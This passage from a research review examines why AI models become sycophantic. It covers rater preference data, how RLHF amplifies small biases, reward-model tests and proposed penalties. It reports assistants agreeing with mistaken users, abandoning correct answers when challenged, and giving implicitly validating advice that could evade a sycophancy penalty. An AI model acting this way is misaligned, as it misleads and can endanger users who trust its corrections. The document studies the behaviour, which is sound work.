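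The regression did not show whether raters favour agreement with users who are mistaken. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in the first of three studies in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two replies, usually from different models; and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose the best of four replies. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and graded the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim.

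A language model graded the replies. It first labelled each claim by how well the evidence supports it, using labels such as "valid", "invalid", "contested" and "unverifiable". It then rated each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. For the invalid claim that lightning never strikes twice, a firm correction would score 0, while the two-metre reply would probably score 5 because it validates the claim implicitly. Finally, the grader used both judgements to flag replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting and replies that challenged the user without good reason.

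In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and point out that ties were the most common result in all three datasets, at 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment.

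Ties lower the margin without showing anything about the rater, because neither reply was more agreeable than the other. Leaving them out gives a better idea of how raters chose when the replies differed. The same applies to inappropriate agreement, since both replies or neither had this flag in 80 to 87% of pairs. Pairs in which only the chosen reply had the flag were more common than pairs in which only the rejected reply did, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These two kinds of pairs are the closest that the datasets come to mixed pairs like the one about the oak. The table uses the published figures to calculate how raters chose when ties are left out.

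| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable reply, when one was more agreeable | Chose the reply that agreed inappropriately, when only one did | Avoided the reply that wrongly challenged the user, when only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 61% |

If raters cared only about accuracy, the middle column would be well below 50%. It is above 50% in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and chance is an unlikely explanation because each has more than 2,500 such pairs. If raters cared only about agreement, the last two columns should be about equal, as they are in HH-RLHF. Visitors to Chatbot Arena seem to have wanted both accuracy and agreement. They chose the agreeing reply 74% of the time when it was accurate, but only slightly more than half the time when it was wrong. In Community Alignment, the two preferences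 roughly cancelled out when the user was wrong.

The published margins therefore understate how often raters reward unwarranted agreement when they have the opportunity. The size of the understatement depends on the grader's accuracy. Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies by hand, and the grader matched their majority label on 275. In the other 24 cases, it flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable. So some of the agreement in the middle column was probably acceptable, and raters may have been right to choose it. Random errors would have the opposite effect, pulling every figure in the table towards 50%.

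Random grading errors were probably common. When the researchers had three models grade which reply in each pair was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, any two models' grades matched only 54 to 61% of the time. But by all three models' grades, raters in every dataset chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one.

### Subjects and users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also broke the margins down by subject. Raters often favoured agreement when it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

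The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals and relationships. The margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. One of the researchers' examples of moral and interpersonal claims involves a tenant who plans to punish a negligent landlord with reviews from several fake accounts. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures and included any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only about 100 comparisons, a margin could easily be off by 13 points in either direction.

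On questions that reasonable people dispute, raters in all three datasets favoured agreement more when the question was moral than when it was factual. The margins were 19.6 points for moral questions and 7.8 for factual ones in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 and 9.8 in HH-RLHF, and 3.3 and 1.1 in Community Alignment. Similarity-attraction predicts this difference, because Byrne and Singh found that agreement increases liking more when people can't easily check who is right. The flattery explanation predicts it too, since many moral claims are about the user's own behaviour.

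Users' preference for agreement also varied with how open they seemed to criticism. The grader rated users as closed if they were defensive or treated the matter as settled, and as open if they invited criticism. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was 21.8 points among closed users and 13.4 among open ones. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. When open users in Chatbot Arena made invalid claims, they slightly preferred criticism, with a margin of −3.5 points.

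A user who says that a matter is settled probably holds the opinion firmly, and Philipp-Muller and colleagues found that agreement increased liking about twice as much among people with firm opinions. That fits the attraction explanation. But the user is also saying what kind of reply they want, and may choose a reply because it respects that request.

In the American part of Community Alignment, the margin in favour of agreement was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and only 3.4 for valid ones. This gives some reason to doubt Bhattacharjee and colleagues' suggestion that the dataset's annotators often penalize validation where it is less appropriate. The figure for invalid claims is imprecise because it rests on 375 pairs, which came from about 125 choices among four replies. Still, it is too early to say that these annotators dislike being told what they want to hear.

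### Warmth and hedging

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of sycophancy, which they define as doing too much to protect a user's self-image. They used *ELEPHANT*, their test of social sycophancy in personal advice, to compare the replies that raters preferred and rejected in four datasets, and found slightly more of it in the preferred replies.

The comparison covered validating the user's feelings, giving advice indirectly, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, while 58% of the preferred ones and 54% of the rejected ones gave advice indirectly. In HH-RLHF, validation was rare (5% of preferred replies and 4% of rejected ones), while 47% of preferred replies and 41% of rejected ones were indirect. All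 these differences were statistically significant.

Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Among the requests for advice, 18% of preferred replies and 19% of rejected ones did so, and in HH-RLHF the figure was 55% for both. Accepting the framing is the closest of the three behaviours to agreeing with an opinion. The two-metre reply accepts the man's framing by going along with the idea that the tree is safe, but it needn't validate his feelings or hedge its advice.

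This finding is better evidence that raters like gentle replies than that they like replies that share the user's opinions, since a reply can acknowledge that someone is upset and still tell them they are wrong. *FIGS* (2026) similarly criticizes the test for counting warmth towards sycophancy in its scoring.

The lack of a difference in framing seems to conflict with the 10.6-point margin that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in the same HH-RLHF data. Differences in how the studies measured replies may explain some of this. Cheng, Yu and colleagues recorded only whether a reply accepted the user's framing, so two replies that challenged it counted as equal even if one was much blunter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a seven-point scale that counts the softer challenge as more agreeable, and they graded only conversations in which the user had made a claim. If the difference in bluntness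 explains most of the conflict, then raters in HH-RLHF were partly rewarding tact.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured, for each of three open models, the average difference in internal activity between paired answers that agreed and disagreed with a user's stated opinion. They then used this difference to score replies for agreement in the preference data from each model's training. Chosen replies scored higher on average than rejected ones for all three models, although the researchers conclude that other stages of training contribute more to sycophancy.

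This result is limited evidence about human raters because AI models made many of the choices in these collections. The score may also reflect cheerfulness as well as agreement. Across all the training data, Yang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

### Who wrote the prompts and who chose the replies

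To connect any of these results to similarity-attraction, we need to know whether the raters shared the opinions in the prompts. That depends partly on who wrote the prompts.

Published descriptions of HH-RLHF differ on who wrote the messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that crowdworkers chose replies "as if they had written the requests", which suggests that somebody else wrote them. But Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, had the crowdworkers write the messages themselves, so the labelling was author-coupled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that the crowdworkers played "a simulated user role", which may often be accurate, since some of them probably wrote as users they had made up.

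Visitors to Chatbot Arena also vote on replies to prompts they wrote themselves. They come by choice, so more of them probably ask about things they care about, though some come to try trick questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe Community Alignment's annotators but don't say who wrote the prompts. They suggest that these annotators may have paid more attention to values than Chatbot Arena visitors, who may just pick the reply they personally like.

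If self-agreement drives these choices, the preference for agreeable replies should be strongest in Chatbot Arena, where the opinion in the prompt is most likely to be the rater's own. But when one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Perhaps most of the Anthropic crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF expressed their own opinions in their prompts, or perhaps they sided with the users they had invented, as participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues may have sided with the characters they were playing.

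Attraction to the source should also have more effect in Chatbot Arena. Its visitors know they are usually comparing two different models, so they have two sources to like or dislike, whereas both replies in HH-RLHF could come from the same model. The equal percentages show no such difference. However, the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle either question. Chatbot Arena has more false claims, more moral questions and more users who seem closed to criticism, all of which could affect how often raters choose agreement.

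Similar differences could explain why agreement had so little effect in Community Alignment. Users talked about themselves in 37% of its conversations, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF, and its replies differed less often in agreeability. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, because the margin was just as small (0.7 points) in the English conversations alone.

Warranted agreement clearly accounts for some of the preference. In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims and avoided replies that challenged users without good reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these preferences could still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. But warranted agreement can't explain why raters in HH-RLHF chose the inappropriately agreeing reply 58% of the time, unless the grader often misjudged which agreement was inappropriate.

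These analyses all measured agreement with the user, and none used a record of what the raters themselves believed. Suppose 100 outside raters compare the two replies about the oak, and 59 choose the one that recommends two metres. Perhaps those 59 believe that lightning never strikes twice and the other 41 know that it can, in which case self-agreement explains every choice. Or perhaps all 100 know that it can, and 59 of them think that an assistant should support the person it is helping. The dataset would be the same in both cases. Author-coupled data can't separate these explanations either, because a sincere rater's opinion is also the user's.

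PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, comes closer to providing the missing information. Participants filled in a survey before they talked to AI models and scored the replies, so researchers can link each score to the rater's survey answers. About two thirds of the requests for advice that Cheng, Yu and colleagues studied came from PRISM, but they did not use the survey answers when they compared the replies.

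Even the survey would have helped only a little, because it covers participants' backgrounds and what they generally want from an AI model, not their opinions on the questions they later discussed. A researcher could guess someone's view of immigration from their age, religion and country, but would often be wrong. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so even a complete record of their opinions would contain few cases where the rater disagreed with the user.

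## How a small bias in ratings becomes a bias in the assistant

If raters pick the agreeing reply in 55 of every 100 mixed pairs, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement only slightly higher than correction. But an assistant trained on those scores may agree with users far more often than it did before training. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen and when it won't.

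### How training magnifies a small gap

During RLHF, developers usually reward the assistant for high scores and penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. If training strikes the best possible balance between the two, the result has a simple form:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. The probabilities stay the same when β is 0 and shift towards the highest-scoring replies as β grows, until those replies have nearly all of the probability.

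Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies tend to get larger weights than other replies. Shapira and colleagues express this as

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

where A is 1 if a reply endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is calculated over the replies that the original model would give. It is positive if agreement and high weights tend to occur together, and negative if the high weights go mostly to corrections.

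Suppose that before RLHF the assistant agrees with the man with the oak in 30% of its replies and corrects him in 70%. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another. Raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, so the gap in scores that best fits their choices is ln(55/45), or 0.20. With a β of 5, an agreeing reply gets e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and rise to 0.43 × 2.72, or about 1.17, which is a probability of 54%. The assistant used to correct the man most of the time and now agrees with him slightly more often than not, although the raters were close to indifferent.

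The outcome depends heavily on β. In the same example, agreement rises to only 34% when β is 1, but to 76% when β is 10 and 96% when β is 20. These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of the effect in any real assistant, because β depends on the developer's settings and real training only approximates the ideal solution.

The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed with the man. If it did so in 1% of its replies, a β of 5 would raise that to less than 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the original model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. Strong enough training can still overcome this, since a β of 20 would raise the same 1% to about 36%.

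### Many mild wins and a few heavy losses

Real replies vary in quality, so a single figure such as 55% can't describe every comparison. Only mixed pairs can create a gap in reward between agreeing and correcting replies. When raters compare two agreeing replies, they show which of the two they like better, but not whether they like agreement better than correction. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

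B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply, and ln(P / (1 − P)) is the log-odds of that choice. The log-odds are 0 when P is 50%, 0.20 when P is 55% and about −4.6 when P is 1%. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average reward for correcting ones. Under gentle training (a small β), agreement then rises if B is positive and falls if B is negative.

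B can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement, because log-odds become extreme as P approaches 0. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies recommend standing two metres from the trunk, and raters prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The other tenth tell the man to climb the tree, and raters prefer each of these to a correction 1% of the time. Overall, raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. Very gentle training would therefore make this assistant slightly less likely to agree.

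Stronger training would have the opposite effect. With a β of 5, the advice to climb the tree almost disappears. The two-metre replies remain, and because they score higher than the corrections, agreement rises from 30% to about 75%. B therefore predicts the effect of strong training poorly, since that effect depends mostly on the best replies of each kind.

A few excellent corrections can also reverse the effect of training on agreement. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which most corrections score lower than agreement but a few score much higher. In this example, gentle training increases agreement, while strong training favours the few high-scoring corrections. An assistant that sometimes corrects people very well may therefore be less at risk of becoming sycophantic than one whose corrections are all mediocre.

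Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, raters might prefer one reply to a second and the second to a third, yet prefer the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is 0.32 but the reward model gives agreeing replies a lower average score. They prove that a positive B guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only if B is large compared with the error in the fit. For a 55% preference, with every P between 10% and 90%, an average error of 1.8 percentage points is enough to remove the guarantee, though the reward model may still favour agreement.

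The theorems also treat each prompt separately, as if the developer had unlimited ratings for it, whereas real reward models have to extrapolate from limited ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a reward model could learn a general rule that agreement is good, but their theorems don't prove that it will. The last step of the attraction explanation therefore still assumes that raters' choices lead to a general preference for agreeing with users.

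### The author-coupling conjecture

The theory assumes raters are biased, whatever the cause, so it gives no reason to prefer similarity-attraction over rival explanations. It does counter an objection to all of these explanations, that a small effect on ratings couldn't matter much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to bias that comes from a rater's state, which shows that the mechanism has little to do with agreement in particular.

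Shapira and colleagues mention siding with the user and self-agreement as possible causes of the bias. Their author-coupling conjecture is that if self-agreement contributes much to it, author-coupled labelling should produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling.

Suppose raters choose the reply that matches their own belief 60% of the time and have no other bias. If the man with the oak rates the replies to his own message, P is 60%. If outside raters do it and only 30% of them believe the myth, P is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46%. If agreement starts at 30% and β is 5, the man's ratings raise it to 76% and the outside raters' ratings lower it to 16%.

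The advantage of outside raters shrinks if many of them believe the myth. If 60% did, P would be 52% and agreement would rise to 39%. And if raters choose the agreeing reply only because they side with the user, outside raters may choose it as often as the man does.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no later study appears to have trained assistants on both kinds of labels and compared them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest by comparing preference datasets, but they didn't train any models on the data.

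### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from tests that Sharma and colleagues had developed. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the replies written to support the user had the higher average score, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive reward tilt. This tilt was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three reward models gave similar results, although the largest had more than ten times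 as many parameters as the smallest.

The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The tilt towards agreement on the others may not be entirely due to agreement itself, because the two sets of instructions could also have produced replies in different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing replies may have sounded more encouraging, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. Agreeing was not always a mistake, either. For example, in one sample prompt the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

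A positive tilt doesn't prove that raters rewarded false replies, because a reward model can learn to favour agreement when the users in its training data were usually right. The theory rules this out by treating every prompt separately, which real reward models don't do.

The researchers then checked whether the tilt predicted how an assistant's replies would change under best-of-N selection, which means sampling N replies and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. This resembles the reweighting in RLHF. If a fraction U of replies score no higher than a particular reply, selection multiplies that reply's probability by

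N × U^(N − 1)

When N is 10, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes almost four times as likely, and one at the median becomes about a fiftieth as likely.

Larger values of N produced more sycophantic replies on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement, and fewer on prompts where it favoured correction. The theory predicts this, but it isn't a demanding test, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the replies. The result does show that the tilt carries over to replies from a different model that wasn't told to agree or correct.

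Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. This test is closer to how developers build assistants, but it is a single comparison, and the reward model used in that training may have had a different bias from the three they measured.

More recent reward models have the same problem to varying degrees. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. It tested each model only on questions where the model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view, so an inability to identify the correct answer can't explain the errors. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

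Developers built two of these reward models on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, yet one favored replies that agreed with mistaken users 31% of the time and the other 58%. How they train a reward model therefore seems to make a large difference. The oldest of the five favored replies that agreed with users about equally often whether the users were right (60%) or wrong (63%).

Reward models may not exaggerate what raters prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model wrote pairs of replies that differed mostly in how much they agreed with and flattered the user. People preferred the more agreeable reply about half the time. Four reward models also preferred it about half the time on average, though they often disagreed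 with people about particular pairs. AI judges preferred it about 75 to 85% of the time. The human raters in this experiment had hardly any overall bias for the reward models to amplify.

### Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It was trained partly on the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF and partly on AI judgements about harmlessness. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy. In feedback sycophancy, the assistant is more positive about an argument if the user says they like it. In answer sycophancy, its accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In mimicry sycophancy, it repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

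Sharma and colleagues first used best-of-N selection on up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3. As N grew, feedback sycophancy increased while the other two kinds, including mimicry, decreased. But when Claude 2 was trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, both feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased over the course of training.

The theory allows for mixed results like these, because the direction of change depends on which replies the original model gives and how the reward model scores them, and both can vary from task to task. Feedback on arguments is also where a preference for shared opinions should matter most, since the quality of an argument is harder to check than who wrote a famous poem. But praising an argument because the user likes it is close to flattery, so the increase in feedback sycophancy is weak evidence for attraction to similar opinions.

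To see how much sycophancy the reward model failed to filter out, Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of it without retraining it. They started each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. Best-of-N selection with this version consistently produced less sycophantic replies than selection with the original, even where the original had reduced sycophancy.

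The difference was larger when they returned to their collection of popular misconceptions. A model instructed to agree with the user wrote 4,096 replies to each one, a few of which might still be truthful. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available, but the reward model scored a false one higher.

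Measured changes during training have been much smaller than the jump from 30% to 54% in the worked example. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues examined, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models are an imperfect test of the theory because their developers trained them directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and AI models supplied many of those preferences.

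Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a bias build up gradually as they trained a small Llama model with rewards from an AI judge. They gave the judge 20 pairs of grading instructions, with one in each pair emphasizing a value such as supportiveness and the other emphasizing its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the first kind agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. Training amplified a small incentive, but only modestly, even though the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy.

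### Penalizing agreement

If training amplifies a preference for agreement, developers could subtract that preference from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose the following correction for prompts in which the user's stance is false:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

The penalty λ is set just high enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was in the original model. In the worked example, λ would be 0.20, which cancels the gap exactly and brings agreement back from 54% to 30%. The correction removes only the agreement that training added, so the assistant still agrees with the man and sends him to the tree 30% of the time.

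A larger penalty would reduce agreement further, but it would also change the assistant more. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all assistants no more sycophantic than the original model, theirs is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep most of the other benefits of that training, though they haven't tried it in practice.

An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of penalty can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, asked for feedback on 300 poems, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. Choosing replies by the original reward increased how much the feedback depended on whether the user liked the poem, and using the corrected reward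 reduced it.

Such a penalty reduces only the sycophancy that its detector catches. A detector of explicit endorsement would miss the two-metre reply, which accepts the myth only implicitly. Training would favour such replies, because they keep the reward for agreement and avoid the penalty. The assistant would seem less sycophantic while giving the same dangerous advice. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem with a reward based on written criteria. Some sycophancy remained after the researchers penalized it, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score. In those cases, even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic reply.

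Developers would also have to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. If developers could reliably identify false beliefs, they could reward accurate replies directly and would have less need for the penalty.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the reward models' preference for agreement by deleting the pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreement with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The signals that lead a reward model to favour agreement seem to overlap with those it uses to recognize a good answer.

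## Sources of sycophancy other than human raters

An assistant can be sycophantic before anyone has rated its replies. Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after preference training, but they take the original model's rate of agreement as given. If most of an assistant's sycophancy is present before preference training, or comes from something other than ratings, the psychology of raters can explain less of it.

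### Agreement before any ratings

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models questions in which a user described their background and views, for instance on politics, and asked the assistant to choose between two answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large models already tended to take the user's side after pretraining alone, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. The tendency was stronger in larger models. Perez and colleagues thought these models might have picked it up from the internet, where people often talk to others who share their views.

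Attraction to similar opinions could contribute to sycophancy even without raters, by helping to sort people into like-minded groups whose conversations become training text. Changing how developers collect ratings would not affect this source of sycophancy.

Other researchers disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. In 2023 someone reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy, though some models that OpenAI had trained further clearly agreed with users. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, and more of it after Google trained them to follow instructions.

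Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of five open model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Besides checking whether the answer changed, they measured how firmly the model had held it:

lead = ln(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer))

The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces this lead, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a pretrained model gives 60% to the correct answer about lightning and 30% to the myth. The correct answer's lead is ln(60/30), or 0.69, so a push of 1 changes the model's answer. After further training, the model gives them 95% and 1%, and the lead is ln(95/1), or 4.55. A push of 3 now leaves the answer unchanged, although it is three times as large as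 the earlier push.

In these tests, training after pretraining made the typical lead two to twenty times larger. Counting changed answers can therefore make a finished assistant look less sycophantic than the pretrained model, even if the assistant gives the user's claim more weight.

All the pretrained models gave some weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on it. So part of a pretrained model's apparent deference is a tendency to repeat text from the prompt.

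By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often. Preference training didn't always make this worse. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on written examples gave in most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at each training stage.

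The distinction explains some of the conflicting results, but not the one about OpenAI's models, because that researcher used one of the 2022 tests. Differences in training text are a more likely explanation. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions and found that they became sycophantic at very different times.

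Each trial used a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai supplied the assistant's first verdict, and a user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. A K2-Horizon model already gave in to disagreement in the earliest version they tested, while an Apertus model rarely did so until its developers fine-tuned it on written examples. In OLMo 3, disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Two thousand training steps later, after the developers began mixing in instructions and answers, the increase was 59 points.

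Most of the models already gave in before post-training, and post-training changed the average amount by a median of 11 points, up or down. But post-training largely determined which stories a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern for one Tülu 3 model. Using the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the prediction error, once they had allowed for how that version answered without pressure. Using a different assistant built on the same pretrained model removed only 19%. Preference data could therefore affect which subjects an assistant is sycophantic about, even if its average score hardly changes.

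### Written examples

Between pretraining and preference training, developers fine-tune a model on written examples of good answers. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after this stage in three open models. The table gives their results on questions from the 2022 tests, their closest measure of agreement with an opinion. A model that sided with users and against them equally often would score 50%.

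| Model | After pretraining | After written examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

About half of each final model's excess over 50% was already present after pretraining. Preference training added about a sixth of the excess in Tülu 3, a twentieth in OLMo 3 and nothing in SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came from its last stage of training, which used problems with checkable answers and no raters choosing between replies.

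We can't tell from these shares what preference training would do to a model that started out less sycophantic, because a model that already agrees with users 92% of the time has little room to get worse. AI models also made many of the choices in this preference data, so even the one-sixth share in Tülu 3 can't all be attributed to people.

Fine-tuning on examples sharply increased how often the models showed two other kinds of sycophancy, validating users' feelings and giving advice indirectly. A third kind, accepting the user's framing, is closer to agreeing with an opinion and was already common in the pretrained models.

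On a third test, Yang and colleagues' simulated user argued against the model's correct answers, then gave reasons and citations. The pretrained models abandoned their answers more often than the finished ones did. Yao and colleagues found the reverse when the user objected without explanation. A pretrained model may keep its answer after an unexplained objection but change it after a detailed one.

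The three models had many chances to learn agreement from written examples. Yang and colleagues estimate that the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many written examples as preference comparisons. The four datasets that scored highest for agreement were all collections of written examples.

Human raters may still have influenced those examples. More advanced AI models, already trained on preferences, wrote a sizeable share of them. If raters reward one assistant for agreeing and that assistant then writes training examples for another, the second can learn to agree even if no rater ever judges its replies. Yang and colleagues couldn't check whether this had happened because the companies that built the more advanced models don't publish their training data. As a preliminary check, they scored a separate collection of human preferences and found less agreement in it than in either kind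 of training data, but one collection can't rule out this indirect influence.

Anthropic's Claude 2 was sycophantic even before its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and written examples probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during later training, but it persisted. Human ratings may therefore help explain why sycophancy survives, even where they don't explain how it started. This explanation assumes much less about raters than similarity-attraction does, because raters who don't prefer agreement could still miss enough errors that the reward model never learns to penalize sycophancy.

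### AI judges and warm replies

Developers can also reward agreement by accident when they replace human raters with an AI judge. In the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the judge's instructions made a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Claude Opus had written those instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but its version of "social harmony" still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

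Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with instructions that emphasized such values, 36.9% with instructions that emphasized their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Emphasizing these values therefore added only about two points over the neutral judge. Of 20 randomly chosen values tested instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Attraction to similar opinions did not produce this increase. The AI judge applied criteria that treated support as agreement, and a conscientious human rater using them might make much the same choices. Some of what looks like rater psychology in preference data could also come from the guidelines that developers give to raters. An AI judge isn't wholly independent of human raters, though, since it may have learned from their choices what a good reply looks like.

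Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic, even without a judge to score its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations to be warmer, with the aim of keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to write in this style. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

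Much of that increase isn't specific to sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher when users stated no belief. But the gap was wider when users stated a false belief, and wider still, at 12.1 points, when they also expressed emotion.

The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Error rates then ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the warm models made more errors. Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth to increase errors because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from text in which warmth and avoiding contradiction go together.

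This means raters could cause sycophancy without favouring agreement. If they choose warmer replies, and a warmer model is also less likely to correct people, their choices will produce an assistant that agrees more. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did favour empathetic replies, according to the regression by Sharma and colleagues. But the friendly style that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on quality ratings, so it isn't clear how much raters reward warmth for its own sake.

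### What the assistant knows about the user

Some sycophancy depends on the text an assistant receives just before it replies. Many assistants keep a profile of the user or notes from earlier conversations, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with doubtful claims. In one condition, a one-paragraph description of the user came directly before the message.

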